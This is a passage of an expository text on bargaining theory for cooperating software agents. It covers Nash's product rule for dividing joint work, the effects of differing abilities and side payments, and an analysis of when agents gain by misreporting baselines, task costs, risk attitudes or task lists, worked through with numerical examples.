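A lottery over roles can't bring an agent's expected work below M, but the formula can assign less than M. If the worths in the blocks example are 3 and 11, the formula gives agent 1 no work and agent 2 all 8 units, leaving each with a utility of 3. But the plan needs two agents, and even the lighter role takes 2 units of work.

The product falls steadily as the division moves away from equal utilities, so the best available deal is the one closest to equal. Agent 1 takes the light role every time, which gives utilities of 1 and 5 and a product of 5, instead of the 9 that equal utilities would give.

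This happens whenever the baselines differ by more than T − 2M, which is 4 here. Agent 2's expected work therefore rises with its worth only until its worth reaches 7. Above 7, it always has the heavy role, so it does the same 6 units with a worth of 70 as with a worth of 7.

The limit can also change which plan the agents choose. Suppose they have a second plan, whose roles take 1 and 8 units of work, for a total of 9, one more than the first plan. If agent 1 takes the light role, the utilities are 2 and 3, and their product is 6, compared with 5 for the first plan. Agents who can draw lots only within a single plan therefore choose the second, which takes more work but divides the gains more evenly. The equal-surplus formula applies to a given plan, and the plan with the least total work is sure to have the largest product only if its roles allow the agents to reach equal utilities.

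Task-oriented domains don't have this problem when the baselines are stand-alone costs, because an all-or-nothing lottery can always split the surplus equally.

### Agents with different abilities

So far, each hour of work that one agent avoids has added an hour to the other's work. That no longer holds if the agents have different abilities, and the product rule can then choose an inefficient division.

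Take a single divisible job, such as labelling a set of images that two firms both need. Agent 1 could do it all in one hour and agent 2 in two hours. If they don't reach a deal, each does the whole job for itself, so their baselines are 1 and 2. If agent 1 does a fraction x of the job, then

agent 1 works x hours and saves 1 − x

agent 2 works 2(1 − x) hours and saves 2x

The product of the savings is 2x(1 − x), which is largest at x = ½, so each agent does half the job. Agent 1 works for half an hour and saves half an hour, while agent 2 works for an hour and saves an hour. Together they work 1.5 hours, although agent 1 could have done the whole job alone in 1 hour.

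Agent 2's slowness doesn't affect the division. If agent 2 needed ten hours for the job, its saving would be 10x, the product would be 10x(1 − x), and the agents would still do half each. They would then work a total of 5.5 hours on a job that agent 1 could do alone in one hour. Agent 2's slowness multiplies its savings under every division by the same factor, which doesn't change which division has the largest product. This is the scale invariance that Nash required. It seemed harmless when the change was only from minutes to hours, but here it means that a real difference in speed has no effect on the division.

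Other rules handle the two-hour case differently:

| Rule | Agent 1's share of the job | Hours saved by agents 1 and 2 | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of savings | 1/2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Equal savings | 1/3 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Largest total savings | 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 |

Equalising the savings wastes even more time than maximising the product, because it gives the slower agent a larger share of the job. Maximising total savings wastes none, but agent 1 then gains nothing from the deal and has no reason to accept it.

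### What side payments would recover

If agent 2 could compensate agent 1, this conflict would disappear. Agent 1 would do the whole job in one hour, and agent 2 would pay it the equivalent of one hour's work. Each agent would then gain 1 compared with no deal, which is the same as agent 2's gain under the half-and-half split and twice agent 1's.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein discuss the same loss in a case where the agents' goals conflict and a coin toss decides whose goal they pursue. If agent i wins, it gains wᵢ − cᵢ. If agent 1 wins with probability p, the product of expected utilities is

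p(1 − p)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂)

The product is largest at p = ½, whatever the worths and costs. If winning is worth 10 to one agent and 2 to the other, a fair coin gives them 5 and 1 on average, a total of 6. Letting the first agent win every time would produce 10, but the second agent would get nothing. With side payments, the first agent could always win and hand over half of its gain, leaving each with 5. Zlotkin and Rosenschein accept that the fair coin is inefficient and note that a product-maximising mechanism would split the gain equally if the agents could transfer utility.

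They still leave out side payments, because software agents may have no common currency. A promise of future work could replace money, but then somebody has to decide when to believe the promise and how much debt an agent can run up. Without a limit, an agent can keep settling old promises with new ones.

Payments don't guarantee efficiency either. Rosenschein had earlier worked with Eithan Ephrati on the Clarke tax, a voting procedure in which agents may have to pay a tax. In their other 1996 article, Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that the tax has to leave the group, so the agents lose whatever they pay, a loss they describe as the price of stability. Bargaining over roles avoids the tax, but the half-and-half split shows that it can also be inefficient when the agents have different abilities.

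### Why not multiply the costs?

To divide the burden, the agents subtract each agent's work from a baseline and multiply what is left. Multiplying the costs themselves doesn't work well, whether the agents make that product as small or as large as possible.

In the blocks example with worths of 3 and 6, the acceptable deals range from expected work of 2 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2 to expected work of 3 and 5. The product of the two agents' expected work is 12 at the first extreme and 15 at the second. Minimising this product gives the whole surplus to agent 1, and maximising it gives the whole surplus to agent 2. Maximising the product of savings splits the surplus equally. Maximising the product of expected work also favours deals that include pointless work, so a designer would first have to rule out inefficient deals.

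*Matching Markets with Chores* (Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani, 2024) examines both options in a related problem, where several agents share an equal number of chores. Each agent must do exactly one chore's worth of work, possibly made up of fractions of different chores. An agent envies another if it would rather have the other's bundle. When the items are desirable, maximising the product of utilities is efficient and keeps envy within a factor of two. The paper examines whether some version of the product does the same for chores.

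They first tried minimising the product of costs. In their counterexample, agent 1 finds the easy chore a burden of 1 and the hard chore a burden of C, which can be any large number. For agent 2, the burdens are 0 and 1. If agent 1 takes a fraction t of the hard chore, the product is

(Ct + 1 − t)(1 − t)

This falls to zero at t = 1, so agent 1 gets the whole hard chore. Its burden is C, while agent 2's is zero. If the agents swapped, agent 1's burden would be only 1. The rule selects this outcome because one factor is zero, which makes the product zero however large the other factor is.

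They also tried maximising the product of the agents' burdens among efficient allocations. Earlier work by Anna Bogomolnaia and colleagues had shown that this prevents envy when agents don't each have to take exactly one unit, but it can fail when they do. Suppose the easy and hard chores carry burdens of 1 and 2 for agent 1, and 0 and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1 takes a share t of the hard chore, the product is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², which is largest at t = 0. Agent 2 then does all of the hard chore, for a burden of 1, and envies agent 1, whose easy chore would have been no burden to it.

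Adding a constant to every utility would make the numbers positive. As Garg and colleagues explain, this doesn't change whether an allocation is efficient or exactly envy-free, because each agent has one unit of chores under every allocation and so gains the same amount from the constant. But it makes approximate fairness meaningless. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the designer adds 100 to all of them, the worst possible bundle scores 100 and the best scores 101, so every allocation comes within about 1% of being envy-free.

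The constant also affects which allocation has the largest product. Suppose that in both chore examples, each agent's baseline is its burden from doing the whole hard chore. The savings are then proportional to 1 − t for agent 1 and t for agent 2. Their product is largest at t = ½, where each agent does half of each chore and neither envies the other. However, nothing in the problem justifies choosing the hard chore as the baseline, and other baselines would give other allocations.

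A joint plan usually supplies a baseline, since what happens when talks fail determines whether to use stand-alone cost or worth. The choice between them matters more when abilities differ. In the labelling job, suppose each firm would go without the labels if the talks failed, and that each would have been willing to work one hour longer than the job takes it. The baselines are now 2 and 3, and the product is

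(2 − x)(1 + 2x)

The product is largest at x = ¾, so the faster agent does three-quarters of the job and the total falls from 1.5 hours to 1.25. If each agent's worth is two hours above its stand-alone cost, the faster agent does the whole job and no time is wasted. Raising both baselines by the same amount made no difference when the agents had equal abilities, but here it shifts work to the faster agent, because agents with more to gain from a deal lose a smaller proportion of that gain by working a little longer.

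### Deals that don't reach both goals

The deals so far all satisfy both agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also define two wider types of deal, which can produce a larger product because they give the agents more outcomes to choose from.

In a semi-cooperative deal, the agents work together up to an intermediate state and then toss a weighted coin. The winner goes on alone to its own goal. For example, two agents may want the same block in different slots, but both want a certain stack reversed. Each has a worth of 12 and would spend 10 to reach its goal alone. If they toss a fair coin at the start, each has an expected utility of ½(12 − 10) = 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, the winner needs only 2 more operations, and the expected utility is ½(12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein print 4 for this example, but that leaves out the work the loser has already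 done. Their own general formula gives 3.)

In a multi-plan deal, the agents toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue, and both then work on it. Suppose each agent wants a different stack reversed and the other stack left alone. Reversing a stack takes one agent 8 operations, but two agents can do it with 2 each. If each goal is worth 10, tossing a coin and leaving the winner to work alone gives each agent an expected utility of 1. If the loser helps, the winner gets 8 and the loser gets −2, so each agent's expected utility is 3. An agent alone in the world would get only 2. Both agents therefore gain from each other's presence, even though their goals have nothing in common, as long as the loser keeps its promise to help.

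Agents may prefer such a gamble even when a joint plan could satisfy both of them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein put five copies of the grey-base problem side by side and add two stacks that both agents want reversed. Achieving its goal is worth 26 to each agent. A joint plan that achieves both goals costs each agent 24 on average, for a utility of 2. The agents can instead reverse the two stacks together, at a cost of 4 each, and then toss a coin. The winner arranges its own blocks at a further cost of 10. Its utility is 12 and the loser's is −4, so the expected utility is 4, and both agents prefer the gamble even though one of them is certain to fail.

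This depends on their worths being low. With a common worth of w, the full plan gives each agent w − 24 and the gamble gives ½(w − 10) − 4, so the full plan is better once w exceeds 30. The product rule doesn't exclude these gambles, so a designer who wants every goal achieved would have to exclude them from the permitted deals.

### Two travellers on a graph

The choice of rule can matter much less when cooperation saves both agents time at once. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) studies two agents that travel across a network, each with its own starting point and destination. Every stop can cause a delay, such as the time it takes to open a gate. At some stops the delay is shorter if the agents deal with it together, but whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. In one example, an agent could leave a stop alone at time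 7. By waiting to leave with its partner at time 8, it reaches its destination at time 18 instead of 19, because the two can help each other again further on.

Unlike Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents, these travellers don't make binding commitments, so a pair of routes is stable only if neither agent could arrive earlier by switching routes. That rules out some attractive plans. In another example, the agents could travel together through four stops, but agent 1 would do better to leave after the third. Knowing this, agent 2 would leave after the second, so agent 1 would leave after the first. The only stable plan is to cooperate at the first stop and then separate.

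Shedlezki and Agmon prove that at least one stable pair of routes always exists. If the pair involves cooperation, the agents meet once, travel together for a single stretch and then part for good. When there are several stable pairs, the agents may prefer different ones, so they have something to bargain over. Each agent's baseline is its travel time on its shortest independent route, and its utility is the time it saves. The agents can use a shared lottery to choose among the pairs.

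Shedlezki and Agmon compared four ways of setting the odds: maximising the product of savings, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the egalitarian rule and the utilitarian rule, which maximises total savings. They used grid maps from a standard path-finding benchmark. In the main settings, 70% of locations allowed cooperation, and cooperating cut the delay there to about a tenth. The table covers only scenarios with more than one stable pair of routes, since otherwise there is nothing to choose. It gives travel time as a fraction of the time on the shortest independent route, and total time as a multiple of the lowest total the two agents could achieve if their routes didn't have to be stable.

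| Rule | Travel time, main settings | Total time, main settings | Total time, shortest journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of savings | 0.394 | 1.017 | 1.066 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.402 | 1.035 | 1.076 |
| Egalitarian | 0.402 | 1.040 | 1.104 |
| Utilitarian | 0.394 | 1.016 | 1.031 |
| Worst stable pair | not given | 1.112 | 1.150 |
| No cooperation | 1 | 2.732 | 1.737 |

In the main settings, the product rule was almost as efficient as the utilitarian rule, and all four rules cut the average journey by about 60%. The gaps were wider on the shortest journeys, where the total was about 10% above the optimum under the egalitarian rule and 7% under the product rule. Even so, the agents stood to lose far more by not cooperating than by using the wrong rule.

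Shedlezki and Agmon conclude that agents can adopt a shared aim, such as the lowest total time, without giving up much individually. The averages support that for a typical journey, but they don't show how the rules divide the savings in a particular case. Two rules can have the same average while favouring different agents. The setting probably also explains much of the close agreement. When the travellers meet at a gate, both get through it sooner, whereas in a joint plan with a fixed amount of work, every unit that one agent avoids falls to the other. The number of stable pairs matters too. There were 1.02 on average when only 10% of locations allowed cooperation, so the agents hardly ever had a choice to make, and 2.58 when every location allowed it.

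## How far does the division move when one report changes?

The formulas for dividing the work use figures that sometimes only one agent knows. Two drivers who meet at an intersection can see from the lanes where each is heading, but neither knows how much the other values getting through. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, who give this example, add a stage before the negotiation in which both agents declare their private information at the same time. The negotiation then proceeds as if the declarations were true.

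When one agent misreports and the other is truthful, the effect depends heavily on which figure is false. Some lies change nothing, while others increase the total work the plan requires.

### Lies that have no effect

Nash's rule is scale-invariant, so an agent gains nothing by multiplying all its reported utilities by the same factor. In a joint plan, that means multiplying both its baseline and the disutility of each unit of work. If the agent doubles only its baseline, its share of the work changes.

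In a pure conflict, where the agents toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue, a false worth is only a change of scale. Even odds give the largest product whatever the worths, so if the goal costs 10, agent 1 can declare a worth of 11 or 1,000 and get the same fair coin. (A declared worth below 10 would imply that it doesn't want to win.)

Work before the toss changes this. Suppose each agent first spends e on something both of them want, and let aᵢ be agent i's worth minus the cost of finishing alone if it wins. If agent 1 wins with probability p, the product is

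(pa₁ − e) × [(1 − p)a₂ − e]

and it is largest at

p = ½ + (e/2)(1/a₁ − 1/a₂)

The agent with less to gain from winning now gets better odds, because it has to spend e whether it wins or loses. For example, let both worths be 10, the shared work cost each agent 2, and finishing alone cost another 2. With honest reports, the coin is fair and each agent expects a utility of 2. If agent 1 passes off its worth as 8, its chance of winning rises to 13/24. Its true expected utility rises to 2⅓, and agent 2's falls to 1⅔. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein have a case with these figures, in which agent 1 lowers its apparent worth by misstating its goal. They give the odds as 4/7, which equalises the reported utilities but doesn't maximise their product.)

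### A false baseline

When two agents of equal ability share a joint plan, agent 1's expected work is (T + b₁ − b₂)/2. If it understates its baseline by δ, its work falls by δ/2 and agent 2's rises by δ/2. The total cost of the plan doesn't change. The reported surplus shrinks to S − δ, and the rule splits that equally, but agent 1 also keeps the δ that it concealed. The true utilities are therefore

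agent 1: (S − δ)/2 + δ = (S + δ)/2

agent 2: (S − δ)/2

In the blocks example, the roles cost 2 and 6 and the agents' true worths are 3 and 6. Agent 1 is honest, and agent 2 varies its declaration.

| Worth that agent 2 declares | Agent 1's chance of the light role | Expected work of agents 1 and 2 | True utilities of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 15/16 | 2.25 and 5.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
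| 6 (true) | 7/8 | 2.5 and 5.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 5.5 | 13/16 | 2.75 and 5.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 |
| 4.9 | no deal | none | 0 and 0 |

Agent 2 gains 0.25 by declaring 5.5 and takes the whole surplus by declaring 5. If it declares less than 5, the declared worths add up to less than the plan's cost of 8, and both agents get nothing.

To stop at exactly 5, agent 2 has to know agent 1's worth. Suppose it knows only that this lies between 2 and 4, with every value equally likely. If agent 2 understates its own worth by δ, the deal fails with probability δ/2, and agent 2's expected utility is

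½ + δ/2 − 3δ²/8

This is largest at δ = ⅔, so agent 2 declares 5⅓. It loses a third of the deals it would have made by reporting honestly, but its average utility rises from ½ to ⅔, while agent 1's falls from ½ to 2/9. Agent 2 is more cautious under uncertainty but still lies, and the lie now destroys some of the surplus as well as redistributing it.

An outsider can't detect the lie from the division alone. Chiappori and Donni (2006), in *Learning from a Piece of Pie*, prove that any efficient division is consistent with Nash's rule when outsiders don't know the disagreement utilities. In the blocks example, honest agents with worths of 3 and 5 would get the same division, with expected work of 3 and 5. An observer could test more by watching many bargains over different amounts, if the disagreement utilities stayed the same. Both agents' shares should then grow with the amount they divide.

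The incentive to understate is stronger in larger groups. Suppose n agents share a plan and can use lotteries to divide the work as they like. The product is largest when each of them gets S/n, so agent i's expected work is

bᵢ − S/n

If agent i understates its baseline by one unit, the first term falls by 1. The reported surplus also falls by 1, which adds 1/n to everyone's work. The liar therefore does 1 − 1/n units less work, which is half a unit with two agents, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. In a group of ten, each of the other nine agents does only a tenth of a unit more, so none of them has much reason to investigate. The liar can gain at most the rest of the surplus, and that share also grows with the size of the group.

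### When the frontier curves

The factor of one half depends on the agents' utilities lying on a straight line. More generally, let φ(u₁) be the most utility agent 2 can get when agent 1 gets u₁. The graph of φ is the frontier. It slopes downwards, so φ′ is negative. If the agents can use lotteries, the frontier never bends inwards, so φ″ is zero or negative.

Understating the baseline by d₁ lowers agent 1's reported utility from every deal by d₁. This has the same effect as declaring a disagreement utility of d₁ instead of zero, which amounts to claiming that a breakdown would hurt less than it really would. With agent 2's disagreement utility at zero, the rule maximises

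(u₁ − d₁) × φ(u₁)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to u₁ is zero:

φ(u₁) + (u₁ − d₁)φ′(u₁) = 0

Geometrically, the line from the disagreement point to the chosen deal rises as steeply as the frontier falls at that deal (Peters, 2021, *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution*).

When d₁ changes, u₁ changes with it. Differentiating the whole equation with respect to d₁ gives

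φ′ × du₁/dd₁ + (du₁/dd₁ − 1)φ′ + (u₁ − d₁)φ″ × du₁/dd₁ = 0

and collecting the terms in du₁/dd₁ gives

du₁/dd₁ = φ′ / [2φ′ + φ″(u₁ − d₁)]

On a straight frontier, φ″ is zero and the fraction is ½. On a curved one, both terms in the denominator are negative, so the fraction is less than ½. Agent 2's utility changes by φ′ times the change in agent 1's, and φ′ is negative, so agent 2's utility falls as agent 1's rises.

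According to *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), the best-known bargaining rules, including Nash's, all give an agent more when its disagreement utility rises and everyone else's stays the same. For Nash's rule, *On the Sensitivity Matrix of the Nash Bargaining Solution* uses the frontier to calculate the derivative of each agent's utility with respect to each disagreement utility, and shows that at least one agent always loses from such a rise.

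A frontier curves if, for example, work gets more tiring the longer it goes on. Suppose two agents share two hours of work, and h hours are a burden of h². Each would otherwise do the whole job alone, so both baselines are 4. With honest reports they work an hour each, for a burden of 1 and a utility of 3. At that point φ′ and φ″ are both −1, and the formula gives 1/(2 + 3), or one fifth. If agent 1 understates its baseline by 0.1, its utility rises by only about 0.02, equivalent to about 36 seconds less work. Each further minute it sheds relieves it slightly less and burdens agent 2 slightly more.

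A corner in the frontier can stop the division from moving. In the blocks example with worths of 3 and 11, agent 2 always has the heavy role, so it gains nothing by understating its worth unless it declares less than 7.

The limit of one half can fail if the agents can't use lotteries. In the earlier plan, the roles cost 3 and 6 and both baselines are 7. If the negotiated deal must name who does which role, the procedure picks utilities of (4, 1) or (1, 4) at random, so each agent expects 2.5. If agent 1 understates its baseline by 0.01, the reported products become 3.99 × 1 = 3.99 and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, so agent 1 gets the light role for certain and gains 1.5 in expected utility.

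The limit also applies only to changes in utility, not to hours or money. Chiappori and Donni give an example in which agent 1's utility is the square root of the money it receives and agent 2's is simply the money. If they divide $100 and get nothing when talks fail, agent 1 receives $33.33. If agent 1 would instead receive $1 when talks fail, its share rises to $37.41. Its utility rises by only about a third as much as its disagreement utility. But the first dollar adds a lot of utility for someone with nothing, so falsely claiming a small payment when talks fail can shift a lot of money.

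People don't follow these theoretical predictions closely. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that experimental subjects responded about half as much as predicted, and showed that risk aversion couldn't explain the difference.

### False task costs

When the agents have equal abilities, a false baseline only shifts work between them, because the plan takes the same total effort whoever does it. A false claim about how much effort a task takes can also send the task to the wrong agent.

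Suppose two agents must share two divisible tasks, A and B. Agent 1's cost is 2 for A and 6 for B, and agent 2's costs are the reverse. Each agent's worth is fixed at 8. If both are honest, agent 1 does A and agent 2 does B. Each then has a cost of 2 and a utility of 6, and the total cost is 4.

Now agent 1 claims that A costs it 6 as well. If it does a fraction x of A and none of B, the reported utilities are

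agent 1: 8 − 6x

agent 2: 8 − 2 − 6(1 − x) = 6x

The product of the reported utilities is largest at x = ⅔, where both are 4. Agent 1's true effort is only 1⅓, so its true utility is 6⅔. Agent 2 does all of B and a third of A, which takes an effort of 4, so its utility is 4. Agent 1 has gained ⅔ and agent 2 has lost 2. The other 1⅓ of agent 2's loss is wasted, because agent 2 puts three times as much effort into its part of A as agent 1 would have.

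Larger and smaller exaggerations have rather different effects:

| Claimed cost of A to agent 1 | What agent 1 does | True utilities of agents 1 and 2 | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | All of A | 6 and 6 | 4 |
| 4 | All of A | 6 and 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 2/3 of A | 6⅔ and 4 | 5⅓ |
| 12 | 1/3 of A | 7⅓ and 2 | 6⅔ |
| More than 18 | 2/3 of B | 4 and 1⅓ | 10⅔ |

Agent 1 can report twice its true cost for A without changing the division, because the honest division is at a corner of the frontier, where a small change in the figures doesn't move it. When the claimed cost x̂ is between 4 and 18, agent 1 does a fraction 4/x̂ of A, so it gains more by exaggerating more. Above 18, agent 1 appears to be relatively better at B, so the rule gives it two thirds of B and none of A. Its utility then falls to 4, well below what an honest report would have given it.

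This result depends heavily on the fixed worths. If the baselines were stand-alone costs, claiming that A costs 6 would also raise agent 1's baseline from 8 to 12. Agent 1 would then appear to gain more from cooperating, and it would still do all of A. It would have to claim a cost above 6 to benefit from exaggerating.

Agent 1 could also lie about its worth in this example. Because of the corner, the division would move only if agent 1 declared a worth below 4. Part of A would then go to agent 2, causing the same kind of waste. So a false baseline does not reduce efficiency only if the deal still goes through and the agents are equally good at whatever work the false baseline shifts.

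### Attitudes to risk

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents care only about expected cost. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average, and its utility function is concave, meaning each extra unit adds less utility than the last. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when agents bargain over riskless outcomes, Nash's rule gives an agent less the more risk-averse it is.

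Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorem and give a condition that helps to explain it. If agent 1 saves x hours, with utility u(x), and agent 2's utility is v(x), the chosen division satisfies

u′(x)/u(x) = −v′(x)/v(x)

The left side is agent 1's proportional gain in utility from a little more of the savings, and the right side is agent 2's proportional loss. Suppose they have 12 hours of savings to divide. If both utilities are linear, each agent gets 6 hours. If agent 1's utility is √x, where x is its share in hours, and agent 2's is still linear, agent 1's proportional gain is 1/(2x) instead of 1/x. At an equal split, another hour would raise agent 1's utility by a smaller percentage than it would lower agent 2's, so agent 1 gets 4 hours and agent 2 gets 8.

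The same happens with any increase in risk aversion. In the standard definition, which Peters also uses, a more risk-averse agent has the utility k(u), where k is an increasing concave function. Taking k(0) = 0 keeps the utility of disagreement at zero. A concave curve that starts at the origin is never steeper at a point than the straight line from the origin to that point, so k′(u) is at most k(u)/u. The new proportional gain, k′(u)u′/k(u), is therefore at most the old one, u′/u.

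Zeuthen's account of concessions leads to the same conclusion. Suppose agent 1 asks for 8 hours and agent 2 offers it 4. With a linear utility, agent 1 would hold out for 8 as long as the risk of breakdown was below 50%. With a square-root utility, it would hold out only if the risk was below about 29%, because 4 hours are worth 71% as much to it as 8.

An agent bargaining over riskless outcomes should therefore hide its risk aversion. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, reports the earlier result that if everyone knows how the agents rank these outcomes, each agent does best under Nash's rule to declare the least concave utility function consistent with its ranking, whatever the other agent declares. With a single good to divide, both agents then appear equally tolerant of risk and get equal shares.

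Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find the theorem hard to interpret because the agreement itself contains no risk. They replace expected utility with a theory by Menahem Yaari, in which agents can dislike gambles and still value every extra dollar equally. Two such agents split a sum equally, however risk-averse they are. This suggests that the penalty for risk aversion in Nash's theory comes from the diminishing value of the good, which expected utility theory can't separate from a dislike of risk.

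The theorem can fail when the agreement is a lottery. Roth and Rothblum (1982) show in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that an agent's risk aversion can then help the agent, hurt it or make no difference. It can help if the lottery might leave the agent worse off than no deal, because the other side has to offer better terms to compensate for the risk.

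Mixed joint plans often have this feature, and the blocks example can produce all three effects. With worths of 3 and 6, agent 1 gains 1 if it draws the light role but loses 3 if it draws the heavy one. Suppose agent 1 is risk-averse and counts every unit of loss double. Its utility is then p − 6(1 − p), where p is its chance of the light role, while agent 2's is still 4(1 − p). The product of the two utilities is largest at p = 13/14 instead of 7/8, so agent 1's expected work falls from 2.5 to about 2.29. An agent in this position would therefore benefit from exaggerating how much it dislikes the heavy role.

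Agent 2 gets 4 from the light role and 0 from the heavy one. Risk aversion changes only the utility of the light role, so it multiplies agent 2's expected utility by a constant and, as with the coin toss, leaves the odds the same.

If the worths are instead 10 and 13, agent 1 gains 8 from the light role and 4 from the heavy one, so it prefers either role to no deal. Risk aversion now harms agent 1 because it makes the heavy role seem nearly as good as the light one. If agent 1's utility is a square root and agent 2's is linear, agent 1's chance of the light role falls from 7/8 to about 1/6, and its expected work rises from 2.5 to about 5.3. Whether an agent should exaggerate or hide its risk aversion therefore depends on whether the heavy role takes more work than the plan is worth to that agent.

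Rausser and Simon consider the theorem fragile even when the agreement includes no lotteries, because it requires one agent to be more risk-averse than another about every gamble. They show that an agent can be more risk-averse about nearly all gambles and still get better terms from every opponent, if the exceptions involve breakdown or outcomes almost as bad. In Nash's theory, an agent's attitude to gambles between good deals doesn't affect how tough a bargainer it is. A designer who wants an agent to seem tough should make it appear willing to risk a breakdown.

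Models that describe the bargaining process produce other exceptions. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* gives cases in which risk aversion raises a bargainer's payoff when two sides with full information take turns making offers. The economist Martin Osborne found that, in a model where the bargainers lack full information, a bargainer may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

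### Honest mistakes

The formulas use only the declared figures, so an honest mistake has the same effect on the division as a lie of the same size. With two agents, the work assigned to each is off by half the difference between their errors. If both overestimate by the same amount, the errors cancel out. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error in each agent's assigned work has a standard deviation of about 0.71σ.

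When the surplus is small, even errors that cancel out can lead the agents to reject a plan that would have benefited both. In the blocks example with worths of 3 and 6, suppose each agent underestimates its worth by 0.6. The difference between the declared worths is correct, but their sum is only 7.8, so the agents reject the plan.

Overestimating can leave an agent worse off than no deal would. If agent 1 mistakenly declares a worth of 4.5 instead of 3, it agrees to expected work of 3.25, which is more than its true worth. As long as the lottery can still split the reported surplus equally, this happens when an agent overestimates its baseline by more than the true surplus.

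Mistakes about task costs can matter much less. In the example with tasks A and B, agent 1 could believe that A costs it 4, twice the true figure, and the agents would still choose the division with the lowest total cost.

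## Which false claims about tasks and goals pay?

An agent that declares its own baseline can name a lower figure. When the baseline is stand-alone cost, the other agent can often work it out from a list of tasks, so a liar has to falsify the list. A postman who leaves a letter off his list seems to have a shorter round. By the equal-surplus formula his expected work is (T + c₁ − c₂)/2, so a lower c₁ saves him work. But he still has to deliver the hidden letter himself, because nobody else knows about it, and whether the lie benefits him depends largely on how much work that takes.

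Zlotkin and Rosenschein began with two postmen who declare their lists before they bargain. They distinguish three kinds of false claim:

- **Hidden task.** The agent leaves a real task off its list.
- **Phantom task.** The agent lists a task that doesn't exist and that it couldn't produce if asked.
- **Decoy task.** The agent lists a task that doesn't exist but that it can create on demand, for instance by scribbling a letter to the address it named.

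A phantom differs from a decoy only if the other agent ends up with the task and asks for the letter.

### How the costs of tasks combine

The success of a lie depends on how costs combine when two lists are merged. Let c(X) be what one agent would spend on all the tasks in list X. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three classes of cost function, each a special case of the one above it:

- **Subadditive:** c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). Doing two lists together never costs more than doing them separately.
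- **Concave:** c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X) whenever Y contains all of X. Extra tasks never add more to a long list than to a shorter list inside it.
- **Modular:** c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). Merging two lists saves only the cost of the tasks that appear on both.

Sending faxes is modular. The only cost is connecting to each destination, and once connected, an agent can send any number of faxes. Two agents who both have faxes for London save one connection by merging their lists, and the total saving depends only on which destinations the lists share.

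Agents can save more than that by sharing work on database queries. Suppose one agent wants the records of female employees earning over $50,000, and another wants those of female employees with more than ten years of seniority. If each query takes two operations, the agents need only three, because they can share the list of female employees. They save an operation even though they have no complete query in common, so the domain isn't modular. Zlotkin and Rosenschein class it as concave, which is right if each query has a fixed sequence of operations. Concavity can fail if an agent can extract the well-paid women from either a list of women or a list of well-paid staff. Adding a request for all women to the query for well-paid women then takes no extra operations, but it takes one if somebody also wants all the well-paid staff.

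The postmen's costs are always subadditive, because a postman can finish one round, return to the post office and start the other. (If postmen didn't have to return, two addresses one step away in opposite directions would cost 1 each but 3 together.) On a map without loops the costs are also concave, and on a star-shaped map with the post office at the centre they are modular.

Loops can break concavity. Suppose three routes lead from the post office to a square across town. The long route takes 4 steps and has three addresses along it, the middle route takes 3 steps and has two, and the short route takes 2 steps and has one. A postman with letters for the square and the long route goes out by the long route and back by the short one, which takes 6 steps. Adding a letter for the short route doesn't lengthen this round. If he also has letters for the middle route, his shortest round uses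 the long and middle routes and takes 7 steps, and adding a letter for the short route then lengthens it by 2 steps.

### The 1996 table

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993), in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, stated the two main results, that no lie benefits the liar in concave domains with all-or-nothing deals, and that decoys often do in subadditive domains. Their 1996 article gives the full table of results, which also depend on the type of deal the agents may make. In a pure deal, each task goes to a particular agent, and chance only breaks ties. In a mixed deal, the agents divide the tasks into two bundles and draw lots for them. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one bundle contains everything.

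| Costs | Deals | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Can pay | Penalty deters | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | No gain | Penalty deters | Can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | Mixed | Can pay | No gain | No gain |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | No gain | No gain | No gain |
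| Modular | Pure | Can pay | No gain | No gain |
| Modular | Mixed | Can pay | No gain | No gain |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | No gain | No gain | No gain |

"Can pay" means that a liar gains in at least one encounter with an honest opponent, though the liar may not know when to lie. "No gain" means that lying doesn't help in any encounter. "Penalty deters" means that the other agent might discover the lie, so a large enough penalty makes honesty the better choice. The three "no gain" entries for hidden tasks under all-or-nothing deals hold only under a further condition.

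### A phantom letter under pure deals

Both postmen have letters for addresses a and b. Address a is 2 steps from the post office, and b is 1 step away in a different direction. Each would walk 6 steps alone, including the walks back. If they cooperate, the one who goes to a saves 2 steps and the one who goes to b saves 4. They toss a coin for the shorter trip, so each expects to save 3.

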